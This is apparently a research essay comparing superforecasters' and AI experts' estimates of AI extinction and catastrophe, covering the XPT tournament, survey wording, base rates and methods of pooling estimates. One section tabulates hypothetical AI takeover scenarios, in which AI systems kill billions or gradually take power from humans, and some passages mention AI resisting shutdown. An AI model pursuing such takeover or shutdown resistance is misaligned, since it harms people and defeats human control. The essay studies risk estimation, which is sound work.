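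General pessimism among specialists doesn't fit some of their other forecasts well. Specialists and superforecasters gave nearly identical estimates for extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes. Karger takes this as evidence that experts don't simply inflate every small probability. It is only moderate evidence, because everyone can start from a similar figure based on the geological record, which leaves less room for temperament to affect the estimates.

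A tendency to expect dramatic change, good or bad, fits the experts' forecasts better than pessimism does. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The two groups differed about as much on extinction, but most people would welcome the growth. The XPT's experts had also been too hopeful about cheap hydrogen and carbon capture.

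### Would feedback correct the pessimism?

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. One argument for this preference is that a general trait affects the estimates, and the superforecasters are the group that has had the chance to correct it.

Suppose Lena tends to expect the worst. She gives a 20% chance to each of 100 possible coups and bank failures, and only ten happen. She can see that she was too pessimistic and lower her next forecasts. If she doesn't, her scores stay poor and she never becomes a superforecaster. Omar, a biosecurity specialist, has the same tendency and gives a 20% chance to a disaster by 2100. Nothing that happens during his career will show him the mistake. If pessimism affects all of a person's forecasts, Lena's practice on coups should also improve her forecasts about pandemics and AI. In that case, where superforecasters and specialists disagree, the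 superforecasters are more likely to be right.

The argument is plausible even if superforecasters know nothing about AI, but it requires that the trait affect short-run forecasts, because only those get feedback. If so, the XPT participants who gave high long-run estimates should have scored worse on the short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such correlation. The tournament could have missed a modest correlation, but a strong, general pessimism should have produced one large enough to detect.

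Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk were especially extreme only in their long-range forecasts, which is a second problem for the argument. If Omar is too gloomy only about distant events, forecasting coups would not have corrected his gloom. Nor would it have corrected a superforecaster's excessive complacency about distant events.

Feedback can also teach people to expect too little change. Most things change little from year to year, so a forecaster who learns to expect this will score well on most questions. But AI changed quickly, and on the XPT's questions about it, superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did, despite their experience in earlier tournaments.

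The feedback argument is therefore a reason to favour superforecasters slightly on subjects close to those they have practised on, such as whether a crisis between two states will lead to war. It is a weaker reason on AI, where there is no evidence that practice has removed a bias and some evidence that it has created one.

### Different starting points

The sceptics in the 2023 debate began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group began from what happened to other species when humans arrived. These starting points can produce very different numbers from the same facts. In an invented example, two forecasters each weigh two ways of thinking about AI. Going by the history of new technologies, they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%. Going by the fate of less capable species, they put it at 50%. A forecaster who gives the second comparison a weight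 of 3% arrives at

0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 50% ≈ 2%.

A forecaster who gives the analogy a weight of 23% arrives at about 12%. The two estimates are close to the two groups' medians in the XPT, even though these forecasters agree about what each comparison implies and disagree only about how much to trust an analogy.

Little evidence bears directly on that weight. The argument from other species also depends on AI becoming far more capable than people, having aims of its own, those aims conflicting with ours, and nobody being able to stop it. The sceptics trusted such chains of argument less than the concerned group did.

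Rosenberg and colleagues list four long-run questions on which the groups disagreed: how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Knowledge of machine learning is most relevant to the first two. Answers to the last depend heavily on a person's view of governments and institutions.

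If outlook is a large part of the explanation, the groups should disagree more about upheaval than about technology, and in the XPT they did. The tournament defined advanced AI by a long list of abilities, and the experts expected it by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. These differences are small compared with the groups' tenfold disagreement about explosive economic growth.

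However, on natural pandemics the experts were closer than the superforecasters to the base rate (how often something has happened in the past), so it is too simple to say that superforecasters follow base rates while experts follow theory. Natural pandemics are the XPT topic best suited to a base rate, because records go back centuries. According to Williams, the teams most often put the rate of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at about 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.62% and the experts' was 8.14%. Even the lowest base rate that teams usually mentioned, 0.1% a year, would imply about 7.5%.

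Participants had good reasons to estimate a lower risk than the historical record suggests, including vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance of disease. But the superforecasters evidently trusted those defences more than the experts did. Their low estimates for AI may come as much from this confidence that people will cope as from reliance on the historical record.

Questions about the past could help separate people's general outlook from their beliefs about AI. Karger would like to ask both sides how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. People who know the same history disagree about this, and the answer doesn't depend on machine learning. If those who think it was a narrow escape also give much higher estimates of AI catastrophe, that would be good evidence that general views about how fragile the world is contribute to the gap, though it wouldn't show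 whose view is right.

### Incentives and peers

An AI safety researcher's salary and standing may depend on other people believing that the danger is serious. An engineer at an AI company has the opposite interest, since frightened governments might restrict the product. Either can sincerely come to believe what suits them. People can easily use this explanation to dismiss whichever side they dislike, so it needs to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

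Industry researchers and academics gave the same median estimates in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, although incentives should have made the industry estimates lower. Williams reports that every group in the XPT, including domain experts, rated biological risk as less likely to cause extinction than either AI or nuclear weapons. If that is right, the biorisk experts must have been more worried about nuclear extinction than the nuclear experts were. Incentives should have led them to rank their own subject as the most dangerous, since that would bring it money and attention. Neither result rules out an effect of incentives on people who work full-time on AI safety, who were a small minority in the survey.

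Peer influence is more plausible, and it could affect both groups. It can't have come mainly from the XPT's own teams, because the gap was already twelvefold before anyone joined one. In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts gave a median of 6% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters 0.5%, according to Karger. But many participants had belonged to a community of like-minded people for years. Critics usually make this point about effective altruists, but it also applies to superforecasters, who form a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters beat the experts at predicting other people's forecasts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

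Karger saw some of this influence in the tournament's discussions. An expert would base a forecast on Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. These exchanges didn't resolve the disagreement. Trusting someone who has spent years on a subject is often sensible, but a hundred experts who all rely on the same book don't provide a hundred independent judgements. The same is true of superforecasters who give a low figure partly because other superforecasters do.

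Both sides in the 2023 debate expected to be swayed if people they respected changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues hadn't yet found a way to tell how much of this was a response to new information and how much was a wish to fit in. An experiment could separate the two by showing forecasters their peers' new estimates, some with reasons and some without, and letting half the forecasters answer in private. If people moved towards their peers only when those peers would see their answers, a wish to fit in would be the likelier motive.

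## Can such small probabilities be measured and compared?

Researchers can compare these estimates within a single study, where everyone answers the same question in the same format. The numbers themselves are much less reliable. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked members of the public about human extinction from AI, the public's median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. By comparison, the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of eight on the same question.

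### Percentages or odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They first gave percentages for the same risks as the superforecasters and experts. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

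| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after examples |
|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The format and the examples changed together, so it's unclear which of them lowered the estimates. The odds format may have done so because people mostly see odds used for rare events, such as winning a lottery, while the percentages they see are mostly between 1 and 99. But someone who has just read an example about lightning may also write a small number because the examples contain small numbers. An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could separate the two effects. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds. Within each pair, one group would see examples of rare events and the other would see examples of ordinary ones, such as a die landing on five.

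The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the institute later repeated the survey without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that AI extinction was as unlikely as any example they were given. High percentages can be just as hard to interpret. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

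Estimates vary a lot even between surveys that use percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey by the same research organisation, in which the US public's median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is more than seven times the XPT public's 2%, a ratio about as large as the one between AI experts and superforecasters. The two surveys used different samples and different questions.

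As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would change estimates by a factor of 600.

The XPT's participants all gave percentages, so the format could have produced a gap only by affecting the groups unequally. Suppose both groups would have said 0.1% in some ideal format, and using percentages raised the superforecasters' estimate to 0.38% and the AI experts' to 3%. On a logarithmic scale, the format would have shifted the superforecasters' estimate about a tenth as much as the public's, and the experts' about a quarter as much. Neither figure is absurd, so the format could in principle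 explain the whole gap.

However, both groups gave much smaller percentages elsewhere in the tournament. They put extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes at about 0.004%, and the AI experts put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.02%. Both groups were evidently willing to give very small percentages when they thought they had a reason to. The format may well have raised both groups' estimates of AI extinction, but it probably explains only a modest part of the gap between them.

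### Better ways to ask

Researchers can test ways of asking about small probabilities by using events whose rates are known. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely someone in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after he told her the figure for lightning. The true figure for stings is around 1 in 50,000. The lightning example raised her estimate, so examples don't always push people towards tiny numbers.

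Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. He also didn't know whether people do better when they think hard about a small probability or when they give their first guess.

The same kind of test could help explain the XPT's results. If XPT participants answered questions about lightning and bee stings, the institute could set aside those who handled small probabilities badly and recalculate the medians for AI. If the experts' median fell close to the superforecasters', difficulty with small probabilities would be a likely cause of the gap.

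A method that works for bee stings might fail for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out that there is enough data on asteroid strikes and eruptions to estimate fairly well how often they happen, but not how well people would respond. AI has caused too few deaths to provide a useful trend. Extending such a trend would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to today's systems rather than the ones people worry about.

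Superforecasters' records don't show how well they handle probabilities this small. Participants in the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities between 0 and 1 to two decimal places, according to *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), so someone who thought an event had a 0.38% chance had to enter 0% or 1%. Most of the events also weren't especially rare. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) examined 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 events, 23 of which happened. It replaced forecasts of zero with 0.1% to avoid infinite values in its analysis.

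The writer Nassim Taleb and his colleagues criticised the project as an attempt to assess extreme risks through something like a sports tournament. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the project was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, never to assess extreme risks, so it needed questions that would resolve quickly.

### How many centuries would it take?

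Nobody can collect a prize or pay a penalty after human extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, the organisers could score the forecasts, but the result would only slightly favour the superforecasters. The superforecasters estimate the probability of survival at 99.62% and the AI experts at 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by 0.9962 / 0.97, or 1.027 to 1. Someone who began undecided between the two groups would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

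In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander thought everyone in the XPT was smart enough to realise this. He also doubted it was worth optimising such low answers very carefully for a tiny amount of extra money or credibility.

To see how much evidence would be enough, imagine many separate civilisations, each of which develops AI and faces the same risk of extinction over the same period. Call the experts' estimate *p* = 3% and the superforecasters' estimate *q* = 0.38%. Each extinction multiplies the odds in favour of the experts by *p*/*q*, or 7.9. Each survival multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), or 0.974. Because these factors multiply, it is easier to add their logarithms. If the experts are right, the average gain per civilisation is

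*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) = 0.062 − 0.026 = 0.036.

Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching them would take an average of 3.0 / 0.036, or roughly 80 civilisations. If the superforecasters are right, the average gain in their favour is only 0.019, and reaching the same odds would take about 160. Even if every civilisation survived, it would take 113.

The same calculation for AI catastrophe needs fewer cases, because the event is more likely on both estimates.

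| Estimates to tell apart | Cases if the higher one is right | Cases if the lower one is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction: 3% and 0.38% | 83 | 160 |
| AI catastrophe: 12% and 2.13% | 26 | 45 |

These are approximations, and the true averages would be somewhat higher because a single disaster can raise the odds well past 20 to 1. In any case, humanity can observe only one century before 2100.

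The lack of feedback allows a gap of any size to persist, but it doesn't explain why the experts' estimates are the higher ones.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

Studies also disagree about which futures to count. The table applies four definitions to some invented outcomes, all of which happen by 2100.

| Outcome | AI catastrophe (XPT) | AI extinction (XPT) | Existential catastrophe (2023 debate) | Extinction or severe disempowerment (AI Impacts) |
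|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills a billion people in a year, then humanity recovers and keeps control | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI quickly kills all but 100,000 people, whose descendants never recover | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills half of humanity and permanently rules the rest, while the economy grows | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI permanently takes all power from humans without killing many | No | No | No | Yes |

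Mixing estimates of catastrophe and extinction can make experts and superforecasters look very far apart or quite close. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes *The Economist*'s summary of the XPT, which gives each group's median for both outcomes. Comparing the experts' 12% for catastrophe with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction gives a 32-fold gap. Comparing the experts' 3% for extinction with the superforecasters' 2.1% for catastrophe gives a 1.4-fold gap.

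Comparisons between studies are vulnerable to this. One commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought Samotsvety's and the XPT's forecasts were hard to compare because they resolve differently, but that the groups would still disagree substantially on the same question. If half of all takeovers left more than 90% of people alive, Samotsvety's 25% for a takeover would imply 12.5% for an AI catastrophe, still about six times the XPT superforecasters' figure.

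The hardest case to define is one in which humans lose control but some survive. In the 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a lasting collapse of the population or the economy. One reader objected that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover would have met this definition, because he expected AI systems that took over to produce a huge economic boom and whoever was in power to keep some humans alive.

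In some of his scenarios, AI systems kill billions of people during a takeover and then give the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In others, nobody dies, and AI systems might gain legal rights, respect most property and gradually acquire nearly all wealth and power through their work. He accepted that people could disagree about how bad a peaceful transfer of power would be, since everyone alive might still live a full life.

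A member of the research team replied that the team had first wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether humanity had lost its long-term potential or whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had begun. Their advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. The researchers asked separately about AI takeover, but conceded that the question was highly imperfect. It counted futures in which humans willingly defer to AI advisers, and it was unclear about people who merge with machines.

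As a check, the researchers had also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (final medians) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 points |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 points |

Broadening the definition of the outcome therefore changed the ratio about fivefold, but it left the groups further apart in percentage points. This check addresses only part of the objection, because a takeover that leaves most people alive wouldn't count under the 60% threshold either. If a quarter of the risk fell within the original definition for both groups, a complete definition would multiply both estimates by four and leave the ratio unchanged. For the groups to agree, the sceptics would have to expect a great many takeovers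 that leave most people alive.

Within the XPT, the definition has a smaller effect. Moving from extinction to catastrophe reduces the gap from eightfold to just under sixfold.

### Small samples and wide disagreement

The XPT's 80 experts included 32 on AI, 15 who studied long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. Of the AI experts, 29 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Two gave far lower figures than the rest. The other 27 answers ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty and were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

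That spread makes the 3% median imprecise. For a random sample of 29, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. If the answers were exactly evenly spaced, apart from the two outliers, those would be about 0.5% and 12%. The lower figure is close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the upper is 31 times as high. The real interval could be narrower, because many people choose the same round numbers. But chance in who happened to take part could account for much of the apparent gap, or could be hiding a larger one. Other surveys of AI researchers have also found medians of several percent, which makes it unlikely that the high estimate is only an accident of this sample. (None of this allows for self-selection, which would remain in a larger sample.)

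The superforecasters disagreed even more. The highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some answered exactly zero. With answers this spread out, the summary figure depends heavily on the method used. For example, five invented forecasts of 0, 0.0001%, 0.3%, 1% and 20% have a median of 0.3% and a mean of 4.3%. Their geometric mean is zero with the zero forecast included and 0.16% without it.

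*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares several such summaries of the XPT forecasts, excluding forecasts of zero. At the 5th percentile, the yearly risk of extinction from AI was about 1 in 80 million, and the risk from nuclear weapons was about seven times as high. But the superforecasters' median was five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons. So even which risk ranks higher depends on which part of the range a summary describes.

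In the 2023 debate, the final medians differed by a factor of 167 and the final means by a factor of 52. Using means instead of medians would shrink the gap by about two-thirds, even with the same answers. Comparing one study's median with another study's mean can therefore be misleading.

Participants' effort also varied. A biology expert in the XPT later wrote of just following everyone else's predictions on AI. Another participant, whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster, didn't think the label was deserved and said that only about a third of the group joined its discussions. A third participant, who dropped out, found it tedious to reword the same scepticism for each question and felt that asking so many questions about extinction encouraged people to think it was likely.

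These are the recollections of a few people who chose to comment, and the problems they describe wouldn't all shift the results in the same direction. The biology expert's copied answers would affect the figures for all experts but not those for AI experts. Dropout is more worrying, because about half the experts left early and may never have revised their first forecasts. But the gap was just as large, about ninefold, among people who stayed involved long enough to answer the survey after the tournament, so dropout doesn't seem to have created it.

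The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research, reviewed the institute's report on the XPT. Its evaluators wanted more statistical measures and more formal inference, which calculates how far chance could explain the results. After the *International Journal of Forecasting* published a version of the report, the Unjournal used the AI model Claude to check it against the evaluators' suggestions. According to this comparison, some changes might have been made in response to the evaluation, but the journal version did not include several of the larger suggestions, including the one about statistics. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude might be wrong, and invited the authors to respond.

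More statistical inference would help, although standard tests don't suit the tournament well. Karger says that the fall in the AI experts' median for extinction, from 6% to 3%, and the narrower gap that resulted would be statistically significant if the forecasts were independent. But he doesn't put much weight on this result, because participants spent months reading one another's arguments. For the same reason, a confidence interval that treats 29 people's forecasts as independent would be too narrow.

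### How LEAP worded its scenarios

One dispute over LEAP was about how the institute worded and reported its question on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader first objected that the survey had asked which scenario would best match reality, not whether any of them would come true. The institute agreed to make this clear.

The reader then raised the larger problem that participants had predicted the panel's votes rather than the probability of each scenario. The two can differ, just as a poll analyst may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win the election. The institute corrected its report after titotal joined the criticism.

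This could make a large difference. Suppose a forecaster, Ines, thinks there is a 40% chance of rapid progress and expects the panel to be almost unanimous about whatever happens. She then expects the share choosing "rapid" to be near 100% or near zero. Her forecast of that share will be 40%, the same as her probability, if she reports the probability-weighted average, but close to zero if she reports the most likely result.

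For estimates of AI catastrophe, the error is fairly small. LEAP's median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. If we assume 5% for moderate progress and treat the reported shares (28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid) as probabilities, the overall risk is 5.3%. It would be 4.3% if the experts' real probability of rapid progress were 10%, and 6.7% if it were 40%, with slow progress making up the difference in both cases. The wording could therefore change the combined estimate by about a quarter in either direction. It probably doesn't explain a large gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same question.

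## How much weight should a forecasting record carry on this question?

A good forecasting record is a reason to take someone's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI more seriously, but there is little evidence that it should outweigh knowledge of AI. Few studies have compared skilled generalists with specialists on equal terms, and hardly any have checked forecasts made more than ten years ahead.

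### Do skilled generalists beat specialists?

The idea that they do owes a lot to Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which scored specialists' forecasts of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. The Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, says the book shows that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" and that ordinary people who follow the news routinely beat them.

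That goes too far, according to *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Experts forecasting in their own fields struggled to beat experts from other fields, and also struggled to beat simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But the book didn't show that they did no better than chance.

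The outsiders the book calls "dilettantes" had doctorates and were forecasting outside their speciality, as Gavin Leech found when he checked the book for Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of the evidence. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts. So the book is evidence that specialists have little advantage over other highly educated people. It doesn't compare specialists with superforecasters, because nobody had identified any yet.

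The Good Judgment Project did identify them, and its most famous result is that they were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. A *Washington Post* column reported a figure of about 30% in November 2013. People now usually cite a later study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, in which the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts on 139 questions.

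However, the study combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. The analysts used a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast. Their market had little trading, which makes prices less reliable. The project's method took people's individual forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and pushed the combined figure towards 0% or 100%. Leech and Yagudin report that when the project's own forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the project forecasters' individual forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

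The last step, called extremizing, can improve a group's score by itself, even if the forecasters have learned nothing new. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group says 70% on many questions and the events happen 85% of the time. The group's average Brier score is 0.150. Squaring the odds turns every 70% into about 84% and lowers the score to 0.128, an improvement of 15%.

In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two employees of Good Judgment Inc., replied that the method had drawn on both regular forecasters and superforecasters, so the study never compared superforecasters with analysts directly. They pointed out that the following year, a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts. This indirect comparison is some evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the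 analysts' market too, but it depends on results from two different years.

It is also unclear how much expertise the analysts' market contained. A reader of the review pointed out that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The analysts were volunteers, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) suggests that people who liked forecasting and were better at it may have been more likely to join. If so, superforecasters' advantage over a typical analyst could be larger than the study suggests.

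In the best study that Leech and Yagudin found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. These results are consistent with the XPT, where superforecasters and experts have done about equally well on the questions that have resolved. The review took only about two weeks of work, but Yagudin is a founder of Samotsvety, so he had no obvious motive to understate what generalist forecasters can do.

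The review also suggests, with 40% confidence, that on complex subjects such as machine learning it might be better to look for specialists who enjoy forecasting than to rely on generalists. Evidence about good forecasters gives this some support. AI Impacts reports that the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters were more intelligent and open-minded than the others, spent more time on their forecasts and updated them more. Those qualities should help on any subject. But the best forecasters also scored higher on political knowledge, which was relevant to most of the project's questions and is much less relevant to whether an AI system would resist being shut down.

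### Does the skill last for decades?

Most old forecasts don't help answer this question. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that it was hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises, because many forecasts were too vague to judge and few came with a probability. One forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would grow to 6.35 billion by 2000. That figure is precise, but without a probability or a range, it's unclear how large an error should count against the forecaster.

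The study by Tetlock and colleagues avoids this problem because it scores probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. The 13 people in the 1988 group and the 34 in the 1997 group judged how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, forecasters also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked professionally on the subject or, in 1997, written about it. That made 15 specialists on nuclear weapons across the two years and nine on borders.

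The table gives average Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The last column shows the score for giving every change a probability of zero.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Others | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
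| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72% for countries that did get them, compared with 52% from non-specialists, and 9% for countries that didn't, compared with 13%. Specialist knowledge made no detectable difference to forecasts about borders. Both groups beat the "no change" rule over 10 and 25 years, whereas individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat it over three years.

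The nuclear result also counts against the idea that specialists always exaggerate the dangers they study. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

The non-specialists in this study were well-educated professionals, not superforecasters, so the study can't show that specialists would beat people with excellent forecasting records. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were fairly easy and covered a calm period of history. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance.

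### From nuclear weapons to AI

An AI catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people differs from these events because there is no comparable evidence to base a forecast on. By 1988, several countries had already built nuclear weapons, and forecasters could look at who had a weapons programme, who felt threatened and who had powerful allies. About 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases ended in a change within 25 years.

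Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons but not on borders because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes borders change. This distinction may be useful for AI, since forecasting it involves both kinds of problem. How quickly systems improve is partly an engineering question, and the XPT's experts forecast AI progress better than its superforecasters did. How governments would respond to a dangerous system is more like the border questions. An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI depends on both, and also on how a dangerous system would behave, which is not like either kind of problem.

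The study's closest parallel to AI extinction is a 1997 question about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which had not happened since 1945.

| Chance of nuclear use within | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists were less worried here, at least for the first 25 years. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in that time, so the specialists have better scores. But if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, their average Brier score would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that "top forecasters are one ill-timed nuclear war from being knocked off their pedestal". The same is true of superforecasters and AI. Low estimates will look good as long as no catastrophe happens, whether the risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

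The two groups gave almost the same estimates for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which had the better record up to 2022 doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Whom to trust

Ezra Karger, who helped run the XPT, declines to say how much weight superforecasters and experts should each get. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he says that superforecasters deserve trust because of their record of accuracy. But he thinks there is a case for deferring to the experts if AI is changing so fast that only people working at the frontier understand it. He resists settling on a figure between the two groups' estimates, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He describes his own views as strongly held, and they barely changed after he saw the results.

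Karger recommends testing any decision that depends on these estimates with both figures, roughly 0.3% and 3%. If both lead to the same decision, there is no need to choose between the groups. If they don't, the decision-maker should be less confident in the decision. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell people who can't wait what to do when the two figures lead to different decisions. Clancy had to make that choice in his work on the benefits of science and leaned towards the superforecasters.

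Lifland, of Samotsvety, published a ranking in 2022. He put individuals with excellent general judgement who had also spent a great deal of time forecasting AI risk first, and named Cotra and Carlsmith as examples. Samotsvety came second and an average of superforecasters third. He put AI specialists with good judgement who had not spent much time on the risk fourth, but was unsure and thought they might deserve second.

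The best reason for this order is that people can build a good record on elections, or a career in machine learning, without thinking hard about AI catastrophe. Lifland gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because most don't see forecasting very powerful AI as part of their job. He also noted that the researchers had given very different dates for human-level AI and for the automation of all labour, although the two are closely related.

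Lifland gave the survey "little weight", but still some. He put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%. When a reader asked what survey result would lower that by ten percentage points, he replied that researchers would have to give about 25% if their answers were fairly coherent, or about 10% if they weren't. This is equivalent to averaging the survey with his own view and giving the survey a weight of 18% in the first case and 14% in the second.

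Lifland's ranking is hard to apply without favouring one's own side. No leaderboard measures general judgement about AI risk, so people are likely to see good judgement in those whose conclusions they find reasonable. People who were already worried may also be more likely to study the subject for a long time. Even the people at the top of the ranking don't offer precise figures. Carlsmith wrote in his report that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

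Others would give all these numbers little weight, whoever produced them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call them speculation presented as measurement. They accept that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't, for example, worry much about alien invasions. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that tournament forecasts about the distant future are more like opinion polls than predictions, because they depend on more intermediate events than anyone can track.

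But a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very low or nothing can be done about it. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that anyone who gives good forecasters no weight would have to be certain that a break with the past had made their records worthless. AI might be such a break, but few people can claim to be certain of that. This is a reason to give a record some weight, but it doesn't settle how much.

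### Pooling the two estimates

The XPT's superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and its AI experts put it at 3%. The simple average is

(0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%.

The geometric mean of the odds, the method Lifland used for Samotsvety, gives a lower figure. The odds are 0.00381 and 0.0309, and

√(0.00381 × 0.0309) = 0.0109,

which is a probability of 1.07%.

The simple average is correct if one group is exactly right and each is equally likely to be that group, because the probability of extinction is then 0.5 × 0.38% + 0.5 × 3%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are trying to read the same evidence and each is as likely to be five times too high as five times too low. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI risk*, an essay that combines many people's estimates, its author defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was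 also a reasonable case for simple averages.

The simple average depends mostly on the higher figure. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038%, a hundredth of their actual estimate, the simple average would fall only from 1.69% to 1.50%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.11%.

People who trust one group more can give it more weight. If *w* is the experts' weight, the weighted average is (1 − *w*) × 0.38% + *w* × 3%. The geometric version multiplies the superforecasters' odds, raised to the power 1 − *w*, by the experts' odds, raised to the power *w*.

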